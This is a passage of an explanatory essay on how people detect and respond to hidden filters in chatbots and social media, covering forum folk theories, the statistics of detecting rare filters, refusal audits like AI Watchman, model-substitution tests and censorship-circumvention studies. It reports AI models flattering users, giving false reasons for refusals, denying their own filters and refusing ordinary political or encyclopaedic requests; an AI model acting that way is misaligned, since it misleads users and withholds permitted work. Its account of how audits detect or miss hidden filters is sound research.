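Over months of use, people do notice some subtle behaviour. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit, looking for discussion of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. As on Facebook, people often noticed by comparing. Some gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, and others compared releases of ChatGPT. One user proposed deliberately bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object. But these accounts come from people who thought they had noticed something, so we can't tell from them how many users missed it or how often the writers were right.

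### Seeing a filter where there is none

Shadowbanning originally meant making a troublemaker's forum posts invisible to everyone but the troublemaker. People now use the word for most ways of hiding or demoting posts without telling the person who wrote them. The best-known figures come from the *CDT Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2022), which the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, carried out with the firm Edge Research. According to MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*, 9.2% of social media users believed they had been shadowbanned in the past year. The figure was 8.1% among Facebook users and 4.1% among Twitter users.

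It is hard to say how many of them were right. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, an article by the researcher who conducted the survey, compares the Twitter figure with a French study. The French team checked more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for signs such as hidden replies, and found that Twitter had restricted nearly one in 40. In the survey, one in 25 American Twitter users believed it had restricted them. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the survey asked Americans about a whole year, while the French team examined a different set of accounts at one time and could find only some kinds of restriction. Even if both rates were 4%, every one of the users' beliefs could be false, because Twitter might have restricted a different 4% of users.

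Most people who suspected a shadowban thought they knew the reason. Thakur reports in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* that 39% blamed their political views and 29% their positions on social issues. Republicans were more likely than others to believe that a platform had shadowbanned them. They had some cause for suspicion, because in 2018 Twitter's search box briefly stopped suggesting the names of several prominent Republicans. Twitter later blamed a bug that had affected hundreds of thousands of users across the political spectrum. If that is true, the people who complained were right about the loss of visibility but wrong about its cause.

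Both the Facebook users and the people who suspected shadowbanning had posts that reached fewer people than they expected. Those who had never heard of a filter blamed their friends or themselves, while those who had heard of shadowbanning could suspect that instead. Publicity about hidden filters may therefore lead fewer people to overlook real filters and more people to suspect filters that don't exist.

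It is especially easy to wrongly suspect a chatbot of filtering, because its answers vary at random. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early choice affects everything that follows, so the same question can produce a full answer one time and a thin one the next, without any filter.

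People often underestimate the patterns that chance alone can produce. If an unfiltered model fails at 20% of a user's tasks, and each failure is independent of the others, a user who gives it 100 tasks has about a 47% chance of seeing at least three failures in a row. If those three tasks happen to be about the same subject, the user may well conclude that the company has restricted that subject.

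A quick test can mislead in the same way. A user might try a request containing a suspect word, then repeat it without the word. With the same unfiltered model, there is a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) that only the second request will succeed, which would look like confirmation of a filter that does not exist.

People then post the most striking cases on online forums. If a million people each give this model five tasks on one subject, about 320 of them will see all five fail, since 0.2⁵ is 0.00032. Those 320 have a reason to post, unlike most of the others. Someone reading the forum could find dozens of honest, detailed and consistent reports of a filter that doesn't exist.

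A commenter in the Reddit data described ChatGPT giving one answer and then reversing it, on subjects from dental care to cars, and concluded that it was built to agree with the user. That may be right, because researchers have documented sycophancy in many models. But random variation can also produce reversals, and Noshin and colleagues could not tell from a post which had happened.

### How many requests it would take

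A real filter that rarely acts is hard to distinguish from this chance variation. Anthropic estimated that the first Fable 5 safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. If it affected all users equally, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* requests would be 1 − (1 − 0.0003)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 26% for 1,000 requests. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would need nearly four months to have an even chance of meeting it at least once, and more than sixteen months to have a 95% chance.

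The odds are very different for the organisations the safeguard was meant to affect. An organisation with average traffic would encounter it in three in ten requests, so it would have a 97% chance of encountering it within ten requests. If the organisation sent ten times as many requests, the share would fall to 3%, and the chance of encountering it within a hundred requests would be 95%.

Meeting a filter is not the same as detecting it, since one weakened answer looks much like any other poor one. An organisation would have to compare success rates. Suppose that Claude normally completes 80% of its tasks and that the filter cuts this to 60%. The organisation could compare a group of tasks that it suspects the filter has affected with a similar group that it knows the filter has not. A standard formula gives the number of tasks it needs in each group:

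*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Slightly different versions of the formula give a little over 80 tasks in each group, so about 80 is a fair estimate.

This assumes that the filter acts on every task in the suspect group. If it acts on only some of them, the average success rate falls by less, and detecting the fall takes more tasks. Halving the fall roughly quadruples the number needed. The table varies only how often the filter acts. Whenever it acts, it cuts success from 80% to 60%.

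| Share of tasks the filter acts on | Overall success rate | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | about 80 |
| 30% | 74% | about 770 |
| 3% | 79.4% | about 70,000 |
| 0.03% | 79.994% | about 700 million |

No individual could detect the filter in the last row from success rates, although it spoils a quarter of the answers that would otherwise have succeeded on the requests it affects. An organisation can reduce these numbers by running the same tasks with and without the suspected filter, or by testing only the subjects where it expects the filter to act. To do this, it needs a good idea of the filter's rule and access to an unfiltered version of the model. Even a clear fall in success would show only that something had changed, and the cause could be a faulty software update.

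### Who is in a position to notice

Among outsiders, organisations that send many similar requests on the filtered subject and can check the results automatically have the best chance of noticing a filter. An AI developer that runs the same few hundred coding tests every week might detect a 20-point fall in the first week. A researcher with one difficult problem could not detect a decline, even if the filter had weakened every answer, because they would not know how well the model would have done without it.

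Knowing the subject also helps users notice omissions. A toxicologist would see that an explanation of snake venom had left out the receptor that the toxin blocks, but would not know whether a filter was responsible. The pharmacology student, who is asking because they don't know about the receptor, is badly placed to notice that it is missing, as is anyone who relies on a chatbot to learn something new.

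Information from the operator can make all this testing unnecessary. Seven of the people Eslami and colleagues interviewed managed a Facebook page or group, and all seven knew about the News Feed filter. Facebook showed page managers how many people each post had reached, and they inferred that their personal feeds worked in the same way. Similarly, if an API reports which model wrote each answer, a developer can immediately detect a fallback to another model that would otherwise take dozens of tasks to find. The developer still can't detect a steering vector or an added instruction this way, because neither changes the model's name.

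The company that runs the filter can see the most, because it can record every request on which the filter acts. At a rate of 0.03%, that would be about 300 requests in every million. The company's engineers can rerun those 300 without the filter and compare the answers, while a user would first have to find them among the other 999,700.

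## How do users and auditors work out what is filtered?

Without the company's records, users and auditors have to infer a filter's rule from the system's answers. Users reword a request, try it again, ask the chatbot what happened and compare results with strangers. Auditors ask fixed questions repeatedly and analyse the answers statistically, which makes their findings firmer but narrower in scope.

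### Theories from the forums

People who use companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are well placed to notice a change, because they may talk to the same character every day. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that users often blamed shorter or shallower replies on a model update or tighter censorship. One asked, "Was the filter reinforced this month?", because a bot now declined scenes it had joined in a month earlier. The comparison is sensible, but it can't distinguish a stricter filter from a new model or chance. The company could have told users the cause, but several complained that they could not reach the companies' staff.

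Filters do cause some of these frustrations. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, many said that the restrictions blocked legitimate fantasy and creative play. They also complained of characters that forgot the story or turned every plot into a romance. The study attributes the forgetting to a limit on how much text the model can process at once, and the romance to a bias in the model. A user who meets all three problems could easily blame them on one hidden rule.

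Character.AI is more complicated because other users write many of its characters. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that people on Reddit differed on whether the user, the platform's developers or the character's creator was responsible for what a bot produced. They also asked one another for advice about shadowbanning, a term they borrowed from social media.

Research on social media moderation describes the same habits. In a survey published in 2018, Sarah Myers West found that people whose posts or accounts had been taken down by platforms formed folk theories to explain what had happened. In 2022 Laura Savolainen used the term "algorithmic folklore" for beliefs about moderation that users pass on informally and that may conflict with platforms' official explanations. Some of this folklore is advice, such as which words to avoid or disguise. With chatbots, useless advice can survive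 because the answers vary enough to make it seem to work.

In the cases that companies later explained, such as ChatGPT's router and Twitter's search suggestions, users were usually right that something had changed but less reliable about why. These cases came to light partly because the users were onto something real, so folk theories are probably less accurate in general than these cases suggest.

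People may also infer too little from a refusal. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 responses each from an AI system. Some answers were correct, some were false, and for most participants the system sometimes declined to answer. These participants rated its answers as no more accurate than did those whose system never declined, although declining some questions could suggest that a system is more careful about the rest. The refusals expressed uncertainty, not safety concerns, so the result applies only loosely to filters.

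### When the operator denies it

A platform's denial can discredit a user's theory even when the theory is sound. Kelley Cotter studied a dispute over shadowbanning among Instagram influencers, who had seen their posts reach fewer people while the company denied that shadowbanning existed. She calls this "black box gaslighting" because only the platform can inspect its algorithm, so its denial carries more weight than the users' observations, and they begin to doubt what they have correctly seen.

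Such a denial can be true and still leave users thinking that their posts aren't restricted. A platform may define shadowbanning as hiding an account completely, and truthfully say that it doesn't do this, while showing some posts to fewer people.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged their filters in the disputes of 2025 and 2026. But a chatbot can produce a denial that its maker never approved, as Claude did when a developer asked about its ethics reminder.

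### Why asking the chatbot doesn't settle it

A chatbot's answers are based only on its training and its current input. If a separate classifier blocks a request before it reaches the model, the model has no record of the decision. It will still produce a plausible answer if the user asks what went wrong.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how well models can identify themselves by putting questions such as "Who are you?" to several openly available models, 500 times each. The models could often name their family and developer. When asked about their size or numerical precision, which is where a cheaper substitute would differ, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time and often refused or made up a figure. The researchers then added a hidden instruction telling models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the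 models usually identified themselves as LLaMA.

The reasons models give for refusing can also be unreliable. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia pages word for word. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined to repeat "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", and its main stated reason was the page's length. The page was longer than 97% of those in the test, but the same model had repeated longer pages more than 380 times. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also sometimes cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying.

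The researchers tested whether the stated reason was the real one. When a model gave length as its reason for refusing a page, they cut the page to 19,000 characters and asked again. The model then accepted some of the shortened pages, which suggests that length had mattered. It refused others again, still citing length. Users can do the same by changing the one thing the chatbot objects to and seeing whether it still refuses.

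### When the user's words never reach the model

Users learn something from rewording a request only if the new words reach the model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a hidden step changes the user's words before the model receives them.

In December 2023 the researchers recruited 2,059 people online and asked each of them to write prompts that would make an image generator reproduce a target picture as closely as possible. The 15 targets came from marketing pictures, graphic design and architectural photography. Participants had 25 minutes and had to make at least ten attempts, with the target and their earlier results in view. Everyone who finished earned $4, and those whose best image was in the top fifth earned another $8. After removing people who dropped out or kept repeating one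 prompt, the researchers analysed 18,560 prompts from 1,893 participants.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three systems without saying which. The first group used DALL-E 2, which took prompts as written. The other two groups used the newer DALL-E 3, whose API by default has the language model GPT-4 rewrite each prompt before the image model receives it. The researchers left this on for one group and, for the other, added a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged, which greatly reduced the rewriting but did not end it. None of the participants knew that their prompts might be rewritten.

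The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it, because the same prompt gives a different image each time. They used CLIP, a neural network that turns images into lists of numbers, to measure how similar each image was to the target, then averaged the ten results.

| Group | What happened to the prompt | Average gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Used as written | – |
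| DALL-E 3, "verbatim" | Mostly used as written | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3, "revised" | Silently rewritten by GPT-4 | 0.0069 |

The verbatim group's gain was modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Rewriting reduced the gain from 0.0164 to 0.0069, a drop of 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The verbatim group had some rewriting too, so the full effect of rewriting may be larger.

To test how much users had been learning, the researchers also ran the prompts people had written for DALL-E 2, unchanged, on DALL-E 3. Similarity rose by 0.0084, about half of the total gain. The other half came from people adapting to the better model. DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of the DALL-E 2 group, and were more likely to build on their previous attempt.

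Rewriting can distort the prompt. The researchers saw that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. Rewriting can also make it harder for users to tell what effect their own changes had. Suppose someone is trying to copy a photograph of an empty street, and their first picture contains pedestrians. They delete the word "busy", but GPT-4 adds pedestrians when it rewrites the prompt. The user sees people in the street again and concludes that the word made no difference, or that the image model can't draw an empty street.

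Even when the rewriter doesn't undo a change, it makes the effect harder to see. If the scores of pictures from one prompt have a random variance of σ², and rewriting adds a variance of τ², a user needs (σ² + τ²) ÷ σ² times as many attempts to compare two wordings equally well. A rewriter that adds as much variance as the image model therefore doubles the number of attempts needed. The 58% loss includes both this effect and plain distortion. Running the verbatim group's finished prompts through the rewriter would show the loss from distortion alone.

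GPT-4 was used here to improve the pictures, not as a safety filter, and it could act on every prompt, whereas most safety filters act on a small share of requests. A user who occasionally meets a hidden safety filter can still learn from their unfiltered attempts, although they don't know which attempts were filtered. The task also rewarded exact copying. Someone who only wanted an attractive street scene might have preferred GPT-4's version.

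### The same questions every two weeks

An auditor can avoid some of the users' problems by fixing the questions in advance and repeating them. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, a system that does this. They chose 421 social and political topics, 20 of them known to be heavily censored on the Chinese web, and collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about them. They saved one version of each page, so that later edits could not affect the results, and translated it into Chinese. About every two weeks, the system prompts each model to repeat every page, then searches the replies for error codes and typical refusal phrases. It also runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier that developers can use.

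Encyclopaedia articles should rarely break a content rule, and the models repeated most of them. The differences were in the topics they refused.

| System, summer 2025 | Refused or flagged, all pages | Refused or flagged, sensitive Chinese topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

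The repetition also revealed unannounced changes. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% of pages, while GPT-5 showed no similar rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from 0% to 20% of pages, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication.

The second of these rises was only two pages. AI Watchman tracks 52 categories on five systems, or 260 trend lines, so a fluctuation with a one-in-a-hundred chance would appear two or three times in a typical round. Dai and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4.1 further, as its refusals on abortion had risen a few days after GPT-5's. They submitted four pages 100 times each. GPT-4.1 always refused "History of abortion" and never refused the control, "Skilled worker". It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other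 12. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds.

The last page shows how a single attempt can mislead. If a model refuses a page three times in four, one user in four will get it on the first try and may tell a forum that there is no filter. Repeating the request shows that the page is near the boundary of what the model will write, but mapping that boundary would take many more requests. The checks make it likely that GPT-4.1 had become stricter about abortion, but they can't connect the change to Texas, because an unrelated update could have had the same effect.

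AI Watchman counts open refusals but not replies that fail to do what the user asked without saying so, which is an important gap for studying hidden filters. When the researchers gave DeepSeek a text about Taiwan to repeat, it instead produced a passage calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or a version with parts removed. The researchers found such replies too laborious to classify automatically, so GPT-5's low refusal rate doesn't show that it withheld less than GPT-4.1.

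Cost also limits audits. One round cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5. Testing all three weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300, and repeating every question enough times to measure chance variation could make that a hundred times higher.

### Comparing topics, countries and languages

Auditors can also learn about a rule without a published list from the company, by changing one feature of a request and keeping the rest the same. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) tested several chatbots on different conspiracy theories. The chatbots were firmest on racist theories and on the attacks of September 11, 2001, and much laxer on the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

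The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, tested whether AI models' refusals vary with the country a request is about. For its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), it asked ten commercial models for things like protest flyers and satirical poems about various governments. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, the models refused on average 14% of requests about governments that tolerate criticism and about 34% of requests about governments that restrict it. Claude, for instance, would make a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to make one against the king of Thailand or the leader of China.

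In *An Export We Don't Want*, the Board explains that it sent its questions from an Australian internet address, mostly to models running in the United States. Thai law would not normally apply to such requests, so complying with it is a poor explanation for the refusals. The Board could not determine the actual reason. It suggested that the models might have absorbed a bias from their training data, or that companies had weighed their legal risks. Only the second would be a deliberate policy, and the refusals would look the same either way.

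A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a study by American academics published in *Nature* in May 2026. Asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said that it is not generally considered one. Asked in Chinese, it said that this depends on the definition. The academics attribute such differences to government-influenced text in the training data, and found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. A user who compared the two answers might well suspect a filter for Chinese speakers, but the difference could have arisen without one.

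A filter can apply in some languages but not others. In February 2025 Dai and colleagues found that DeepSeek refused to repeat their text about Taiwan in Chinese, English, Spanish and French, but not in Russian, so an audit in Russian alone would have missed the restriction.

DeepSeek displays the reasoning text it writes before an answer, so auditors can compare the two. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) did this to find material that appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. This comes closer to observing suppression than counting refusals does, but final answers also leave things out for brevity, and many services don't display their full reasoning.

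### Testing whether two services run the same model

When a service secretly routes a request to another model, auditors may have no refusals to count. They can instead test whether two sources of text behave like the same model. Researchers developed these tests mainly to catch companies that charge for one model and supply a cheaper one, but the same logic applies to any hidden switch between models.

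Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test for models whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. In the main version there were 25, each asking the model to continue a scrap of Wikipedia text.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the service, and the same number from a trusted copy of the model.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same character. Average this count for pairs from the trusted copy, for pairs from the service, and for mixed pairs.
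4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. If both sources run the same model in the same way, the result should be close to zero.
5. Pool all the answers, deal them at random into two piles and repeat the calculation. Doing this many times shows how large a result chance alone produces.
6. Flag the service if its result is larger than nearly all of the random ones.

In symbols, the quantity in step 4 is

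MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

where *p* and *p*′ are answers from the trusted copy, *q* and *q*′ are answers from the service, *k* counts the matches and E means the average. To take invented numbers, suppose that two answers from the trusted copy match in 20 places on average, two from the service in 22, and a mixed pair in only 18. The result is 20 + 22 − 36 = 6. If only 3 of 1,000 random deals give 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

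Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. It had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as compressing the model's weights or adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-made. It nearly always detected a switch to a model from another family. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, meaning particular models at particular providers. Eleven differed from the model Meta had released. All the endpoints of the provider Perplexity failed, and one of them was about as far from the genuine Llama model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each test cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his link to the company and states that no provider learned of the work before publication.

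### What such a test cannot show

A failed test does not show what caused the failure, which could be compression, a watermark, a software fault or a different model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. At several resellers, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical questions fell from about 84% to about 37%. That drop alone did not prove that the resellers had substituted another model. The researchers also used fingerprinting, which compares a service's replies to special questions with the known response patterns of many models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this check, but the researchers still describe a match with another model as supporting evidence, not proof.

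Passing a test shows only how a service handles the prompts in that test. Continuing a Wikipedia article about a bank would never set off a toxicology filter, so a service could pass every round and still send the pharmacology student's question about venom to a weaker model. To detect that switch, an auditor would have to include questions about toxins.

The test also needs a trustworthy baseline, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has a private copy of Claude or GPT-6. An auditor can compare this month's answers with last month's, but a filter that was there from the start would affect both sets.

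Occasional switching between models is harder to detect than a complete swap. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model and a compressed version of it. When one answer in five came from the compressed version, the test flagged the mix about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

Honest providers also differ from one another. They use different software, add default instructions and vary the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Even with the randomness turned off, Cai and colleagues never got the same output from a commercial service and their own copy of the model in 100 queries. An auditor who allows for this variation needs stronger evidence before flagging a provider. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, applied this stricter standard to two older tests, including one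 based on Gao and colleagues' method. Given 200 requests, neither test ever detected a provider that secretly answered a tenth of them with another model.

The company's own method relies on an honest provider's settings shifting all the answers a little, while a substitute model makes a few of them very odd. A trusted copy of the claimed model scores how surprising each answer is. The method then finds the temperature that best explains the whole batch and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. It caught the one-in-ten substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and raised false alarms against honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. It caught nothing in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

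A safety filter that altered one answer in ten might leave a similar trace, but a filter that acted as rarely as the first Fable 5 safeguard would probably not show up in 200 ordinary requests.

A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to avoid this by not relying on specially constructed questions. For each prompt, the test takes one answer from the service and, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, ranks it against about 100 answers from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, the service's answer should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

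Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test reliably catches a determined provider. They see more promise in secure hardware that can certify which model and code it is running. In their trial, using the hardware cut a busy server's output by about 3%. But the provider has to install it, and a certificate for the model would not reveal a filter running on another machine.

### Testing the filter itself

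Some companies publish the small models that they or their customers use as filters, so auditors can feed text straight into them. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models, from Meta, Alibaba and an academic project. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the rates were 68.3% and 43.6%. No single user could have discovered these gaps by rewording a few messages. All the rates are high because the test used sentences from the web that at least one older filter had already flagged.

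Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences, and would have kept 91.3% of the text the classifiers flagged. The researchers had picked many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the share of mistakes in everyday use is probably lower. A chat service may run a published classifier with different settings, or alongside private ones.

Even providers can't always check their filters' decisions. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) point out in *CorrectGuard* that some business customers have contracts that forbid the provider's staff from reading their requests. The provider can count how often its filter acts, but it can't read the flagged requests to find out how many were harmless. An outside auditor knows what is in each test question, but not how closely the questions resemble what people ask. The three published filters that Faulkner and colleagues tested were right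 only 58% to 69% of the time, averaged over 13 sets of test questions. Many of those questions were deliberate attacks, so the figures don't measure how often the same filters would be wrong about a student's homework.

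## When do users get round a filter, and when do they leave?

A user who has noticed a filter can put up with it, try to get round it or go elsewhere. The choice depends mostly on how much they want the filtered content, how hard it is to reach and how good the alternatives are.

A simple model compares staying with the filtered service, getting round the filter and switching to another service. Staying counts as zero. Getting round the filter is worth *B* − *C*, where *B* is the benefit the user expects from the filtered content and *C* measures the drawbacks of getting round the filter, including money, time and the risk of punishment. Switching is worth *A* − *S*, where *A* is the extra benefit the user expects from the other service and *S* measures the drawbacks of switching. If both values are below zero, the user stays. Otherwise, they choose the option with the higher value.

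The pharmacology student with the question about snake venom will probably leave, if only for that one question, because *S* is almost zero. Someone in China who wants to see friends' photos on a foreign network has no good substitute, and so has more reason to try to get round the filter. But *B* is only what the user expects, so people who don't know what a filter is keeping from them may act as if they were missing nothing.

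### Free access that few students used

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when circumvention costs almost nothing. Their experiment involved 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave a randomly chosen group of them 18 months' free use of a tool for getting past the Great Firewall. Similar tools cost up to $25 a month at the time, though some were free.

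Nearly half of the students who received a tool for bypassing internet censorship in China never used it, and most of the others used it for something other than news. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, puts the sample at roughly 1,400 and reports that fewer than 5% of the students who got the tool without further encouragement used it to read foreign news.

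Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news during the first four months. They sent newsletters introducing foreign websites, then set news quizzes with small cash prizes. Among students with the tool, this raised the average time spent reading the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. American subscribers to the paper average 12.9 minutes on its website.

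After the prizes ended, these students still spent 435% more time on foreign news sites, although the percentage is so large partly because they had read so little before. By the end of the experiment, about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for access themselves. SCCEI reports that 52% showed a continued interest in paying, so perhaps fewer than half of the interested students paid.

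The lasting effect helps to explain why the other students had ignored the tool. A few months of quizzes would probably not have removed a fear of the government, and students with no interest in politics would probably have stopped reading when the prizes ended. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated what uncensored news was worth to them. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association. Students who read the news came to trust foreign outlets more and passed on some of what they learned. When a student who regularly read foreign news learned of a censored event, their roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. That was too little to inform the whole student population, given how few students had access before the experiment.

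The free tool lowered *C* but did not change *B*. The experiment concerned political news, and a student who urgently needed a blocked textbook might have behaved differently. Still, the result suggests that few users may try to get round a filter, even when doing so is free, if they have never had what it withholds.

### When a block interrupts a habit

When the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the app's users in China knew what they had lost. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts counted users whose posts carried a location in mainland China. After the block, anyone posting from there had to be using a virtual private network (VPN), which sends internet traffic through a computer elsewhere, in this case outside the country's firewall.

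After China blocked Instagram, the number of people posting each day in the study's sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, about 53% of the earlier figure. Earlier studies had estimated that only 3% to 15% of Chinese internet users got round censorship at all. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place in China's iPhone download rankings in a single day. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that members of an online forum about Instagram were at one point posting several new VPN tutorials a minute. The people who kept using Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who gave up, which is consistent with their having more to lose.

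A VPN installed to reach one blocked site also opens all the others. Before China blocked Instagram, a teenager mildly curious about Twitter had little reason to find a VPN and learn to use it. Once they had one for Instagram, they could open Twitter with almost no extra effort. Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". On the day of the block, Twitter sign-ups from China rose by more than 600%. The new users at first followed mostly entertainers and athletes, but within days they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages about the Tiananmen Square crackdown.

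The protests probably did not cause the rush to Twitter. They had begun three days earlier without a similar increase, and there was no such jump in Hong Kong, where the firewall does not apply. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people continued to use Instagram, but this depends on rough assumptions, such as what share of users attach a location to their posts.

The block still worked in one sense, since nearly half of the users stopped posting. Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect mainly when a block is sudden, when people can't easily replace what they have lost and when the authorities rarely punish evasion. They suggest that China may have tried to wean people off Google by slowing it down for years before blocking it outright. In the months after the Instagram block, VPN services reported more disruption, which made blocks harder to get round again.

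The number of people getting round a filter can also rise without any new block. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) covers the early weeks of the pandemic, when official news was slow to acknowledge the outbreak. After Wuhan went into lockdown in January 2020, the number of people posting to Twitter from China rose by up to 40%, and stayed about 10% higher in the longer term. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, Twitter activity doubled and was still at that level 30 days later. Daily views of Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China had blocked since 2015, rose from about 12.8 million in December 2019 to 14.7 million between mid-February and the end of April.

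Boredom during the lockdown could explain some of this. But Chang and colleagues also found more interest in long-censored subjects that had nothing to do with the virus, such as dissidents and past political events. They found no such pattern on the German, Italian, Persian and Russian Wikipedias, whose readers also faced early outbreaks but no block on Wikipedia.

An AI company can also interrupt a habit or withhold something its users have never had. ChatGPT's safety router interrupted people's conversations with GPT-4o. Fable 5's biology filter was there from the model's first day, but biologists were used to asking chatbots about their work, so it interrupted a habit for them too. If a company slightly weakens some answers without telling anyone, no single event prompts users to look for a way round, and they may gradually switch to something else, as many of China's Gmail users did.

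### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from April 1, 2023 until late April. The ban was open and widely reported, so it can't show how people respond to a hidden filter, but it is the closest case in which researchers have measured circumvention of a restriction on an AI service.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky looked at what the ban did to programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. GitHub records each user's public actions, so they could compare the change in Italy with the change in neighbouring countries over the same days:

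effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

This removes anything that affected all the countries equally. It would not remove something else that happened only in Italy that week.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) first reported, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban and then recovered. The size of the fall attracted attention, but the figure covered only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On an average day 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Given the published margin of error, the fall could be anywhere between about 10% and 90%. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

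A year later the two economists replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They found no significant effect on overall output, but a short-lived increase among less experienced programmers.

| | April 2023 version | June 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
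| Main result | Releases fell by about 50% for two working days among users with a listed organisation | No significant change in overall output |
| Other results | No clear effect on users without a listed organisation | Less experienced users about 10% more likely to be productive for two working days; experienced users closed slightly fewer issues (reported bugs and tasks) |
| Circumvention | A "significant increase" | The same estimates, now called "tentative evidence" |

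The later paper suggests that ChatGPT may have given beginners faulty code that they struggled to correct, or may have distracted them. It treats the owner of any account opened since 2017 as less experienced, a crude measure because a veteran programmer can open a new account.

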